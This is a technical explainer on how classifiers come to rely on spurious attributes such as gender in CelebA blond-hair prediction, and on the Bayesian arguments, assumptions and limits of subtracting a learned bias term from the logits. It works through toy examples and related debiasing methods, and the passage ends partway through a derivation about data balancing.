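# Subtracting a learned bias term from a classifier's logits: the Bayesian argument, its assumptions and its failures

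## How a classifier comes to depend on a spurious attribute

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters until its predictions fit a collection of inputs with known labels. The procedure does not distinguish features that define a class from features that merely accompany it. If most wolves in the collection stand in snow, a classifier can fit the labels quite well by detecting snow. Snow is then a spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but should not decide the prediction.

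Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect real cases. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Another, built to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, relied on markers that differed between hospitals, which also had different rates of pneumonia. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. The fault is easy to miss because the test data usually come from the same collection as the training data and contain the same correlation. Accuracy drops only when the classifier is used on data in which the correlation has changed.

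One remedy is to subtract the spurious attribute's contribution from the trained classifier's output, without changing the classifier itself. Understanding what this subtraction could mean requires a little probability.

### Logits, log-odds and Bayes' rule

A neural-network classifier computes one unnormalised score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z_j for the logit of class j and x for the input,

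p(y=j|x) = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i).

Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, since adding one number to every logit cancels in the fraction. Only the differences matter, and for two classes the difference is the log-odds:

z_1 − z_0 = log [ p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) ].

Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, and log-odds of 2.2 mean odds of about nine to one (all logarithms here are natural ones).

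Bayes' rule breaks these odds into two factors:

p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) = [ p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0) ] × [ p(y=1) / p(y=0) ].

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the input is under class 1 than under class 0. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on how common the classes are. Suppose class 1 makes up a fifth of the data, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and an input is eight times as likely under class 1 as under class 0. The posterior odds are 2 to 1. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, 2.08 − 1.39 = 0.69. Because the terms add, we can remove either one by subtracting it if we know its size.

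### Blond hair and gender

The standard example comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used it for the task of classifying whether a person is blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Researchers still test on it. *HSFM* (2026), for example, includes a harsher version with 5,000 training images for each common combination of hair color and gender and 100 for each rare one.

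Of the 162,770 training images in the full set, *ExMap* (2024) reports that 22,880 show blond women, 71,629 show other women, 1,387 show blond men and 66,874 show other men. So 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, and the odds of being blond are about fifteen times higher for a woman.

Training usually minimises the log-loss (also called cross-entropy), which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that expected log-loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities p(y|x). Using any feature that shifts those probabilities therefore lowers the loss, even if nobody wanted the model to use it. *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*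 (Zhang, Lu and Sang, 2024), which proposes the output correction examined here, starts from this observation.

Gender can change a classifier's answer when a photograph is blurred. Suppose the visible hair is ten times as likely to look that way on a blond person as on anyone else, and that the blur affects men and women alike. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of being blond for each gender gives a 76% probability of "blond" for a woman and 17% for a man, so the same hair is classified as blond on a woman but not on a man. A classifier that ignored gender would have to output 64% for both, and would have a higher log-loss on data like these. Using gender is therefore correct by the training objective. The classifier goes wrong when it is used on a population with different proportions, or when the people it classifies can fairly object to gender deciding the result.

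That explanation covers only doubtful photographs. In a clear one, the hair alone determines the label, so the ideal predictor would ignore gender, but trained networks still use it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the same behavior even in a linear model. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 coordinates. One coordinate gave the label perfectly, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

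Puli and colleagues explain this in terms of margins, or how far each example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. When a linear rule separates the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the log-loss moves toward the rule that reaches a given margin on every example with the smallest weights. They had scaled the shortcut coordinate up by a factor of ten, so a small weight on it gave a large margin on nine examples out of ten. The model classified the remaining examples correctly by memorising their noise, which does not help on new data.

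The factor of ten was chosen to imitate the common finding that networks learn shortcuts first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, derive that order of learning for a small nonlinear network. In their set-up, the true label depends on whether two input coordinates differ, while a third coordinate usually equals the label. They prove that the network learns the third coordinate first and exponentially fast, and that its accuracy on examples where this coordinate differs from the label then tends to zero. The proof requires the share of those examples to shrink to zero as the number of coordinates grows. When the share stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also retains the shortcut.

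Scarce training data can make a classifier depend more on a spurious attribute. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) found in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that gradient descent gives weakly predictive features more weight than the optimal classifier would, and that the excess shrinks as the training set grows.

The label frequencies measure how strongly the attribute predicts the label in the data. These results give good reason to expect that a trained model's reliance on the attribute will sometimes be stronger or weaker than that, so any attempt at subtraction can't determine the model's reliance from the label frequencies alone.

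### A toy data set and the measures of failure

A small artificial data set makes the quantities easy to follow. It has two labels, y=0 and y=1, which are equally common, and one spurious attribute b that is also 0 or 1. The attribute agrees with the label nine times in ten:

p(y=1|b=1) = 0.9 and p(y=1|b=0) = 0.1.

So b=0 and b=1 are also equally common. Puli and colleagues used the same proportions for training. Each example also has target features, the part of the input that should decide the label. The target evidence is the log-likelihood ratio of these features between the classes, and it is positive when they favour y=1.

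A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so the toy data have four groups. The table gives their sizes in a sample of 10,000 and the accuracy of two classifiers on each group. The first classifier outputs y=b, using no other information. The second uses both kinds of information, as trained networks tend to, and its accuracy figures are invented.

| Group | Examples | Attribute-only rule | Mixed classifier |
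|---|---|---|---|
| y=1, b=1 | 4,500 | 100% | 98% |
| y=1, b=0 | 500 | 0% | 60% |
| y=0, b=1 | 500 | 0% | 70% |
| y=0, b=0 | 4,500 | 100% | 98% |

Average accuracy is 90% for the attribute-only rule and 94.7% for the mixed classifier, and neither is low enough to suggest a problem. Three other measures are better at detecting dependence on the spurious attribute.

Group-balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each group, with every group weighted equally. It is 50% for the attribute-only rule, no better than chance, and 81.5% for the mixed classifier. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes group-balanced accuracy the goal of training.

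Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy in the group where it is least accurate, which here is 0% and 60%. *NeuronTune* (2025) describes it as a commonly used metric. It can be far below average accuracy. On CelebA, a standard network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 94.8% overall and 41.1% in its worst group.

The equalized-odds gap comes from fairness research. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines equalized odds as the condition that, among people with the same true label, the prediction is independent of the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues measure departures from this condition by computing the absolute difference in accuracy between the two attribute values for each label, then averaging over labels. For the mixed classifier, the differences are 38 and 28 points, so the gap is 33 points. With more than two labels, a gap of zero is a weaker condition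 than equalized odds because it doesn't measure which wrong answers each group receives. A classifier that guesses at random also has a gap of zero, so the gap is hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In Guo and colleagues' example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with probability 0.8 should be correct. A calibrated model can still depend on a spurious attribute. In the toy data, a model that outputs 0.9 for y=1 whenever b=1, and 0.1 otherwise, is perfectly calibrated and depends entirely on b. Calibration still matters because the correction is computed from the model's probabilities and can only be as good as they are. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident.

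### Correcting the output and not the weights

The correction takes the logit of each class y and subtracts log p(y|b), the log-probability of that class given the attribute b alone. The classifier then chooses the class with the highest remaining score.

In a toy example, the target evidence contributes −1 to the log-odds, mildly favouring y=0, and the attribute b=1 contributes log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. If the two contributions add, which requires an assumption about how the target features relate to b, the model's log-odds are 1.2 and it assigns y=1 a probability of 0.77. With b=0, the same evidence would give log-odds of −3.2 and a probability of 0.04. Subtracting the attribute's contribution (2.2 for b=1, −2.2 for b=0) returns the log-odds to −1 in both cases, so y=1 has a probability of 0.27 and both examples are labelled y=0.

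Some methods repair the model itself. Sagawa and colleagues train the model to minimise the loss of the worst group, and other methods refit the last layer on balanced data. All of these require the ability to change the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues consider the case where a company offers its model as a service and outsiders see only the output. Even the owner may hesitate to retrain a large model, since this takes a good deal of computation and the new version has to go through industrial testing again.

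Output probabilities are enough for the subtraction, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant that all classes share. The predicted class alone is not enough. The method also needs a value for the bias term on each new input. Some earlier methods of correcting outputs require the attribute of every person they classify, for instance to apply a separate decision threshold to each group. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small extra network, the patch model, to compute the bias term from the input. This avoids retraining the classifier but still requires a modest set of examples marked with both label and attribute.

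The correction can be read as the reverse of an older method for combining models. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, multiplied the probability distributions of several models and renormalised the result. On this reading, the biased classifier is a product of two experts, one for the target features and one for the attribute, and the correction divides out the attribute's expert by subtracting its log-probabilities from the classifier's logits.

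A more closely related earlier method corrects for differences in class frequency. A classifier that sees one class in 99% of its training data will favour that class. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) correct for this by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. With frequencies of 99% and 1%, this moves the log-odds by 4.6 toward the rare class. They trace the subtraction to work on binary classifiers around 2000, and add a tunable factor that multiplies the subtracted term, because the probabilities of neural networks are often uncalibrated.

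Liu and colleagues extended the adjustment from rare classes to spurious attributes. In their example, 99% of stop signs in the United States are red, so a classifier may learn the colour instead of the word and fail on a faded sign. They replace the class frequency with the joint frequency of the label and the attribute, p(y,b). For a given input, this equals p(y|b) multiplied by p(b), which is the same for every class, so adjusting with either one ranks the classes identically. They build the term into the training loss, so their method still needs access to the weights.

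## Two Bayesian derivations of the correction

Subtracting log p(y|b) makes sense only if the remaining scores estimate something useful, and two arguments from Bayes' rule show what they estimate. Zhang and colleagues compare the training data with an imagined population in which the attribute carries no information about the label. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) divides the input into two parts and works out what each contributes. The resulting formulas are almost identical but rest on different assumptions.

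### Rebalancing the groups

Take an input x from which the attribute b can be read off with certainty, such as a photograph that plainly shows snow. Conditioning on b then adds nothing to conditioning on x. Bayes' rule, applied among the examples that share this attribute value, gives

p(y|x) = p(y|x,b) = p(x|y,b) p(y|b) / p(x|b).

The factor p(x|y,b) is the probability of this input within its group. The factor p(y|b) is the share of label y among examples with attribute b, and it reflects the correlation between label and attribute. The factor p(x|b) is the probability of the input among all examples with attribute b, whatever their label.

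*Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (Hong and Yang, 2021) defines a balanced distribution, which lacks that correlation. Inputs within each group look as they did before, each attribute value is as common as before, and all k labels are equally common at every attribute value. For CelebA, the balanced distribution would still contain 94,509 women and 68,261 men, but half of each sex would be blond. There would be many more blond men than in the real collection, but they would look like the ones already there.

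With a hat for probabilities in the balanced distribution, Bayes' rule gives

p̂(y|x) = p(x|y,b) (1/k) / p̂(x|b).

The denominator has changed too, because a different mixture of labels makes some inputs more common and others less. Dividing this equation by the previous one removes p(x|y,b):

p̂(y|x) = [ p(y|x) / p(y|b) ] × [ p(x|b) / (k p̂(x|b)) ].

The second bracket contains x, b and k, but not y, so it multiplies every class by the same number. In logarithms it adds one constant to every logit, and the softmax cancels such constants. What remains is

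p̂(y=j|x) = exp(z_j − log p(y=j|b)) / Σ_i exp(z_i − log p(y=i|b)).

This is the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. (Their statement of it uses the same p(x|b) for both populations, and the probabilities would then generally fail to sum to one. The proof keeps the two apart, and both drop out.)

Counting examples gives the same answer. In the toy data, a sample of 10,000 has 4,500 examples with y=1 and b=1, and 500 with y=0 and b=1. Suppose a pattern of target features occurs in 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. Then 450 examples with the pattern have y=1 and 150 have y=0, so a perfect model outputs 0.75 for y=1. In the balanced distribution, each group has 2,500 examples and the pattern occurs 250 and 750 times, so the correct output is 0.25. The formula gives the same result without new data, since 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83 and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 are in the ratio 1 to 3, which normalizes to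 0.25 for y=1.

The algebra predates its use on deployed models. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, proved the corresponding result for rare classes, with class counts in place of p(y|b). Hong and Yang then added the attribute. Their theorem starts with a model of the balanced distribution and derives what that model should predict on the biased data, which is the opposite direction from Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

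### What the rebalancing argument needs

The first equality above, p(y|x) = p(y|x,b), requires x to determine b. Zhang and colleagues justify it by treating b as an implicit input, because b influences how x comes about. But b can influence x without x determining b. For example, a person's gender influences a badly blurred photograph of them, but it may be impossible to tell from the picture. If x doesn't determine b, p(y|x) is an average over the possible attribute values, and no single p(y|b) is the right divisor. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the probability of the attribute given the input must be 1 for one value and 0 for the others, and give the example of a bird that stands either on land or on water.

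The argument also requires p(x|y,b) to stay fixed while the group sizes change. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, call this the invariance of mechanism. If the blond men in a new collection mostly have dyed hair with dark roots, while those in the training data did not, then p(x|y,b) has changed, and subtracting log p(y|b) does not correct for this.

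The model must also output the true p(y|x) of the training population, which is a demanding condition. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the corresponding condition for class frequencies the calibration assumption. In a clear photograph, the true probability of the correct label is close to 1, and dividing the class probabilities by 0.9 and 0.1 leaves it close to 1, so in theory the correction is harmless. But some trained networks, like the linear model of Puli and colleagues, rely on the shortcut even when another feature determines the label. Such a network isn't computing p(y|x), so the theorem doesn't apply to its output.

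Finally, every group must have nonzero probability in the training data. If no blue cubes appear, p(cube|blue) is zero, a perfect model also gives cubes zero probability for blue objects, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. More generally, Liu and colleagues note that when the correlation holds in every example, nothing in the data separates the attribute from the features that should decide the label.

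These assumptions do not include conditional independence, which would mean that the target features do not depend on the attribute once we know the label. The derivation never splits p(x|y,b) into parts, so the theorem holds even if blond hair looks quite different on men and on women. The resulting prediction is the best one for the balanced distribution, but it may still depend on the attribute.

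### The toy data worked through

In the counting example, the target features are three times as likely under y=0 as under y=1, so they alone give odds of 1/3 for y=1. Suppose the true label is y=0. With b=1, the attribute multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving the model odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75 for the wrong label. Subtracting log 9 from the log-odds divides the odds by 9, which restores 1/3.

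With b=0 the model's odds are 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27. The model predicts the right label, but with far more confidence than the target features justify. The correction again restores the odds to 1/3. The table also includes the mirror cases, in which the target features favour y=1 by 3 to 1.

| Target evidence (odds for y=1) | Attribute | Model's odds | Model's label | Corrected odds | Corrected label |
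|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | b=1 | 3 | y=1 | 1/3 | y=0 |
| 1/3 | b=0 | 1/27 | y=0 | 1/3 | y=0 |
| 3 | b=1 | 27 | y=1 | 3 | y=1 |
| 3 | b=0 | 1/3 | y=0 | 3 | y=1 |

The correction changes a label only when the attribute and the target evidence disagree and the attribute is stronger. This happens when the evidence odds are between 1/9 and 1 for b=1, and between 1 and 9 for b=0. An input with evidence odds of 20 to 1 keeps its label for either value of b.

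### Splitting the input into two parts

Clark and colleagues worked on language tasks and on questions about pictures, where the trouble often comes from one identifiable part of the input. A model may learn that "tennis" is the usual answer to questions beginning "What sport" and stop looking at the picture. They therefore write the input as two views. One, x_b, holds the features behind the shortcut, here the type of question. The other, x_t, holds everything else. Their derivation has five lines, in which the sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class":

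1. p(y|x) = p(y|x_t, x_b)
2. ∝ p(y|x_t) p(x_b|y, x_t)
3. = p(y|x_t) p(x_b|y)
4. = p(y|x_t) p(y|x_b) p(x_b) / p(y)
5. ∝ p(y|x_t) p(y|x_b) / p(y)

Line 1 rewrites the input as its two views, assuming that together they lose nothing. Line 2 applies Bayes' rule with x_t held fixed and drops the denominator p(x_b|x_t), which does not depend on the label. Line 3 makes the main assumption, that the two views are conditionally independent given the label, and so replaces p(x_b|y, x_t) with p(x_b|y). For coloured digits, this would mean that once we know a digit is a 3, knowing its colour doesn't help us predict how someone drew it. Line 4 applies Bayes' rule again to turn p(x_b|y) into a prediction of the label from the shortcut features, and line 5 drops p(x_b) because it is the same for all classes.

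The term p(y|x_b) is what a bias-only model estimates. Rearranging line 5 gives the quantity that Clark and colleagues want:

p(y|x_t) ∝ p(y|x) p(y) / p(y|x_b).

Training a model for p(y|x_t) directly is usually impossible, because there is no way to remove the shortcut features from the input. For example, a question without its question type is no longer a question. The product avoids this problem because a model can learn both p(y|x) and p(y|x_b) from ordinary data.

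This argument doesn't require x to reveal the attribute. Suppose, in a toy example, that the attribute features are only four times as likely under b=1 as under b=0. The label odds given those features are (0.9×4 + 0.1) to (0.1×4 + 0.9), or about 2.8 to 1, well short of 9 to 1. With target evidence of 1/3, the model's odds are 0.95. Assuming b=1 because it is more likely, and so subtracting log 9, gives odds of 0.11 instead of the correct 1/3. A bias-only model that sees the same features outputs odds of 2.8, and subtracting the logarithm of those odds gives exactly 1/3. So if conditional independence holds, a bias term computed from the visible features can be correct even when one looked up from the most likely attribute value is not.

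The five lines all concern a single population, and they give the best prediction from x_t in the training data. To apply that prediction in a new setting, one must also assume that the target features of each class look the same there, which is again a form of the invariance assumption. As in the rebalancing argument, the bias-only model also has to be accurate, and the full model has to estimate p(y|x).

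### The class-frequency factor

The factor p(y) in line 5 prevents the class frequency from being counted twice, since both predictions, p(y|x_t) and p(y|x_b), already include it. If a class makes up 1% of the data and neither view of an input carries information about the class, each prediction gives odds of 1 to 99, and their product gives odds of about 1 to 9,800. Dividing once by the class odds restores 1 to 99.

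Clark and colleagues nevertheless leave out p(y) in practice. In MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, the classes are equally common, so p(y) is constant. In their reading-comprehension tasks, the answer is a position in a passage, and a bias-only model that points to positions cannot easily learn class frequencies. For the questions about pictures, they wanted to remove the effect of class frequencies anyway.

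This last reason changes what the method estimates. If we divide p(y|x) by p(y|x_b) without multiplying by p(y), the result is proportional to p(y|x_t)/p(y), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x_t|y). This likelihood reflects only the target evidence and does not favor common classes. The rebalancing argument gives the same result when conditional independence holds, because p(x|y,b) then varies between classes only through p(x_t|y).

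CelebA shows how much p(y) can matter. Hair like that in the earlier blurred photograph is ten times as likely on a blond person as on anyone else. The table gives the probability of "blond" after each treatment.

| Subtracted from the logit of class y | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 17% |
| log p(y given gender) | 91% | 91% |
| log p(y and gender) | 91% | 91% |
| log p(y given gender) − log p(y) | 64% | 64% |

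All three corrections remove the difference between women and men. Two of them also remove the effect of only 15% of the people in the collection being blond, so they raise the women's figure as well as the men's. The last keeps that effect and gives 64%, which is what a classifier blind to gender would output on the original collection. The choice of correction can change the label. If the hair were only three times as likely on a blond person as on someone who isn't blond, the odds of "blond" would be 3 without class frequencies and about 0.5 with them. The labels differ whenever this likelihood ratio is between 1 and 5.7. Leaving out class frequencies gives the right label for a population that is half blond, and including them gives the right label for the population in CelebA.

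For plain class frequencies, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) writes the general rule as subtracting the training log-frequency and adding the log-frequency of the new setting. The same rule works for an attribute:

corrected logit = z_y − log p_old(y|b) + log p_new(y|b).

If p_new(y|b) = 1/k, the added term is constant and the result is the correction of Zhang and colleagues. If p_new(y|b) = p_old(y), the result is the version that keeps class frequencies. Both require someone to know or choose p_new. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) addresses the case where the new frequencies of classes, rather than attributes, are unknown and keep changing, so a fixed adjustment cannot track them.

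### Group-balanced accuracy as the starting point

Liu and colleagues reach the subtraction by a third route, which begins with the accuracy measure. They ask which classifier has the highest group-balanced accuracy. Because this measure gives every group the same weight, assigning an input x to class y earns credit in proportion to the sum, over attribute values a, of p(x|y,a). A classifier can send each input to only one class, and its choice for one input does not restrict its choice for another. The best classifier therefore picks, for each input separately, the class with the largest sum. Written in terms of what a model can estimate, the rule is to choose the y that maximises

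Σ_a P(y,a|x) / P(y,a).

This is their Proposition 1, which holds even when x doesn't determine the attribute. When x does determine it, only one term of the sum is nonzero, and taking logarithms gives the model's logit minus log P(y,b).

Subtracting log P(y,b) ranks the classes the same way as subtracting log p(y|b), whether or not the classes are balanced. In the toy data with b=1, the joint frequencies are 0.45 and 0.05, and the conditional frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, so both pairs have a ratio of 9. Dividing out the bias-only expert, as Clark and colleagues do, gives the same ranking if the classes are equally common or if one drops p(y). Otherwise the ranking can differ, as it did in the hair example.

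Liu's proposition also implies that the correction can lower ordinary accuracy. Of the 600 toy examples with b=1 and evidence odds of 1/3, 450 have y=1. The uncorrected model labels all 600 y=1 and gets 450 right, while the corrected model labels them all y=0 and gets 150 right, so ordinary accuracy over the 10,000 examples falls by 3 points. Group-balanced accuracy rises by 5 points, because accuracy falls by 10 points in the large group and rises by 30 in the small one, and the average runs over four groups. Correcting therefore hurts a user whose future data look like the training data. It helps if the proportions will change, or if errors in a small group matter as much as errors in a large one.

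### Adding the term during training

Everything so far takes a finished classifier and subtracts. Clark and colleagues, Hong and Yang, and Liu and colleagues all do something else. They add the bias term to the network's logits while training it, compute the loss from the sum, and at test time use the network's own logits with nothing added. On an input with attribute b, the probability that enters the loss is

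exp(h_y(x) + log p(y|b)) / Σ_i exp(h_i(x) + log p(i|b)),

where h_y(x) is the network's logit for class y. The loss is lowest when this expression equals the true p(y|x). The network's own logit must then be log p(y|x) − log p(y|b), plus a constant, which is the score that one would get by subtracting from an ordinary classifier. In both cases the plus and minus signs do the same job, although "add the term" and "subtract the term" sound like opposite advice.

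In the toy data, the added term favours y=1 by 2.2 in log-odds when b=1. If the label is y=1, the sum already gives it a probability of 0.9 before the network has learned anything, so the loss is low and the example changes the weights little. If the label is y=0, the network's own logits must favour y=0 by 2.2 to reach even odds. Liu and colleagues describe this as a larger required margin for small groups. Because the added term already accounts for the attribute, the network has to use other features to reduce the loss further.

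Menon and colleagues compare the two procedures for class frequencies and expect the same solution when the training objective is convex, as in logistic regression. Neural network objectives are not convex, so the added term is likely to lead training to a different local minimum. The equivalence is weaker still for an attribute, because log p(y|b) varies from input to input, while a class-frequency term is one fixed number per class, which almost any model can represent. A simple model that cannot compute log p(y|b) from x will learn different things under the two procedures, even when the objective is convex.

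Subtracting the term after training and adding it during training also give different results when the attribute is recorded but not visible in the input. Suppose a hospital's files contain a binary attribute that can't be detected in the images, and that the toy proportions apply. An ordinary classifier cannot have used the attribute. Given target evidence of 3 to 1, it outputs odds of 3, and subtracting log 9 because the file records b=1 produces odds of 1/3 and the wrong label. If the term is added during training instead, the sum correctly combines the image and the file, the network learns the image's part, and dropping the term leaves odds of 3 (again assuming that the image and the recorded attribute are conditionally independent given the label).

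Groups missing from the training data are another case. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding objects in six shapes and six colours, where each shape appears in only two to five of the colours during training. For a combination that never occurs, p(y|b) is zero, so subtracting its logarithm after training is undefined. Adding log 0 during training, however, gives the absent class a probability of zero whatever the network outputs. Training on blue spheres therefore never lowers the network's own score for "cube", and the network may still recognise a blue cube later. Tsirigotis and colleagues compare the effect to a soft mask. Their version of the method, which infers the attribute with a second network, was the only one they tested that consistently improved on ordinary training in this task. The improvement is an empirical finding, since a network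 can't learn directly what a group looks like from data that doesn't include it.

They also prove that, if the network is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities, training with the added term maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy. The bound is the accuracy of predicting the label and attribute together, which can't exceed the accuracy on the label alone. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the method maximises group-balanced accuracy itself, but they assume that the attribute can be determined from the input.

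Later papers apply the training form to data without a single labelled attribute. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) applies Hong and Yang's theorem to chest X-rays, and *MAVias* (2024) computes the bias term from descriptive tags for irrelevant things in an image. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds together the outputs of several bias models. By line 5 above, adding separate terms is right if the attributes are conditionally independent given the label, except that the sum repeats the class frequencies. If two attributes always occur together and each has odds of 9, the pair also has odds of only 9, and subtracting both terms from a trained model's logits would turn odds of 3 into 1/27. Han and colleagues fit their bias models one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, which should limit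 this double counting.

### Keeping the attribute and relearning its meaning

The same decomposition can serve the opposite purpose. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, start from the observation that a spurious attribute often still carries information in a new setting, only with a different meaning. They call features stable if their relation to the label is the same everywhere, and unstable if it changes. For two classes, with both kinds conditionally independent given the label, they prove that

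log-odds(y | both) = log-odds(y | stable) + log-odds(y | unstable) − log-odds(y).

This is line 5 of Clark and colleagues in logarithmic form, except that Eastwood and colleagues replace the middle term with one suited to the new setting. They learn this term without any labels from that setting.

Their procedure uses the stable features as an imperfect teacher. A model of the stable features assigns each new example a provisional label, drawn at random according to the model's probability. A second model then learns to predict these provisional labels from the unstable features. Because the provisional labels contain errors, its probabilities lie too close to the middle, and a formula corrects them:

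p(y=1 | unstable) = [ p(provisional label 1 | unstable) + e0 − 1 ] / (e0 + e1 − 1).

e0 and e1 are the shares of true 0s and true 1s that receive the right provisional label. The procedure can estimate both without any true labels, because a calibrated model's probabilities indicate how often it is right. Conditional independence matters here too, because it ensures that errors in the provisional labels are unrelated to the unstable features.

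Suppose that the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time, so the evidence odds are 3 or 1/3. Suppose also that the attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time in training but now agrees 10% of the time. If we draw provisional labels at random from probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, e0 and e1 are both 0.625. Among examples with b=1, 40% receive the provisional label 1. The formula gives (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1, which is the true share of these examples with label 1. An example with evidence odds of 1/3 and b=1 then has odds of 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27. The old model would have given odds of 3, and plain subtraction would have given 1/3.

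Eastwood and colleagues show that the denominator, 0.25 in this case, is also the fraction of a labelled example that an unlabelled one is worth. A weak teacher therefore requires more data, but any teacher better than chance is sufficient with enough data.

One experiment used synthetic data of nearly this design, with attribute agreement of 95% and 70% in two training settings and 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, a method that uses only stable features scored 74.9%, and relearning the attribute's term scored 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. Gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, relearning the term raised the same model's score by between two and three points in each style. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, all the methods compared performed about equally well once properly tuned.

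Relearning is the better choice when the attribute is merely unreliable, like the background of an animal photograph. It is unsuitable when people object to the attribute having any influence, such as gender in hiring, because it restores that influence in whatever form the new data support.

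## What the corrected decision still depends on

Zhang and colleagues aim for an output that predicts the label accurately and is independent of any information about the attribute. Their theorem guarantees the best prediction for the balanced distribution. These goals are the same if the target features are independent of the attribute given the label. Otherwise, even a perfectly corrected classifier's prediction can change when only the attribute changes.

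### The same features, opposite answers

Suppose the input consists of target features t and a plainly visible attribute b. The corrected probability of class y is then proportional to p(t|y,b), which does not depend on b if t and b are conditionally independent given y.

But what a feature indicates about the label can depend on the attribute. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre suggests anaemia in a man but is normal for a woman. Suppose a binary feature is present in 75% of examples with y=1 and 25% of those with y=0 when b=1, and the percentages are swapped when b=0. Seeing the feature then multiplies the odds of y=1 by 3 when b=1 and by 1/3 when b=0. In the toy data, where the attribute agrees with the label nine times in ten, the model's odds are 27 and 1/27. Subtracting the bias term changes them to 3 and 1/3. This removes the influence of the label frequencies, but the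 prediction is still y=1 when b=1 and y=0 when b=0.

This classifier is right 75% of the time in all four groups, so its equalized-odds gap is zero. Ignoring b and using only the feature would lower group-balanced accuracy by 25 points, to chance, because the feature is equally common under both labels in the balanced distribution. The formula treats a hiring model that counts a career break against women but not men the same way as a doctor's use of a patient's sex to interpret a blood test, although many people would object to the first and few to the second.

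Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, prove a guarantee that holds even when the answer flips. It covers all populations that share the same class frequencies and the same p(x|y,b) but differ in how the attribute relates to the label. If, in the balanced distribution, the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the features in use are known, then the balanced prediction has an expected log-loss no higher, in any of these populations, than always predicting the class frequencies. An input that reveals b meets this condition automatically, so the ideal correction, with class frequencies kept, has this guarantee in the theorem's setting.

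The protection can disappear when the input mixes the attribute with the label and doesn't reveal the attribute itself. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the label y and the attribute b are numbers, and the input has two coordinates, y − b plus noise and y + b plus less noise. Adding the coordinates cancels b. But the best predictor for the balanced distribution gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so part of b remains. If the relation between b and y changes enough, this predictor does worse than one that ignores the input. Puli and colleagues therefore train a representation, such as the sum, that meets their condition. Subtracting a term from a finished model's output cannot do this, because it leaves the representation unchanged.

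### Subtraction as data balancing

A common remedy for spurious correlations is to resample or reweight the training data until label and attribute are independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study when this works. Their jointly balanced distribution is

Q(x,y,b) = P(x,y,b) × P(y)P(b) / P(y,b).

In the toy data, an example whose attribute matches its label gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and any other example gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. These weights give every group the same total weight.

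If x determines b, we can replace P(x,y,b) with P(x)P(y|x), and P(y,b) with P(y|b)P(b). Dropping the factors that are the same for every class gives

Q(y|x) ∝ P(y|x) P(y) / P(y|b).

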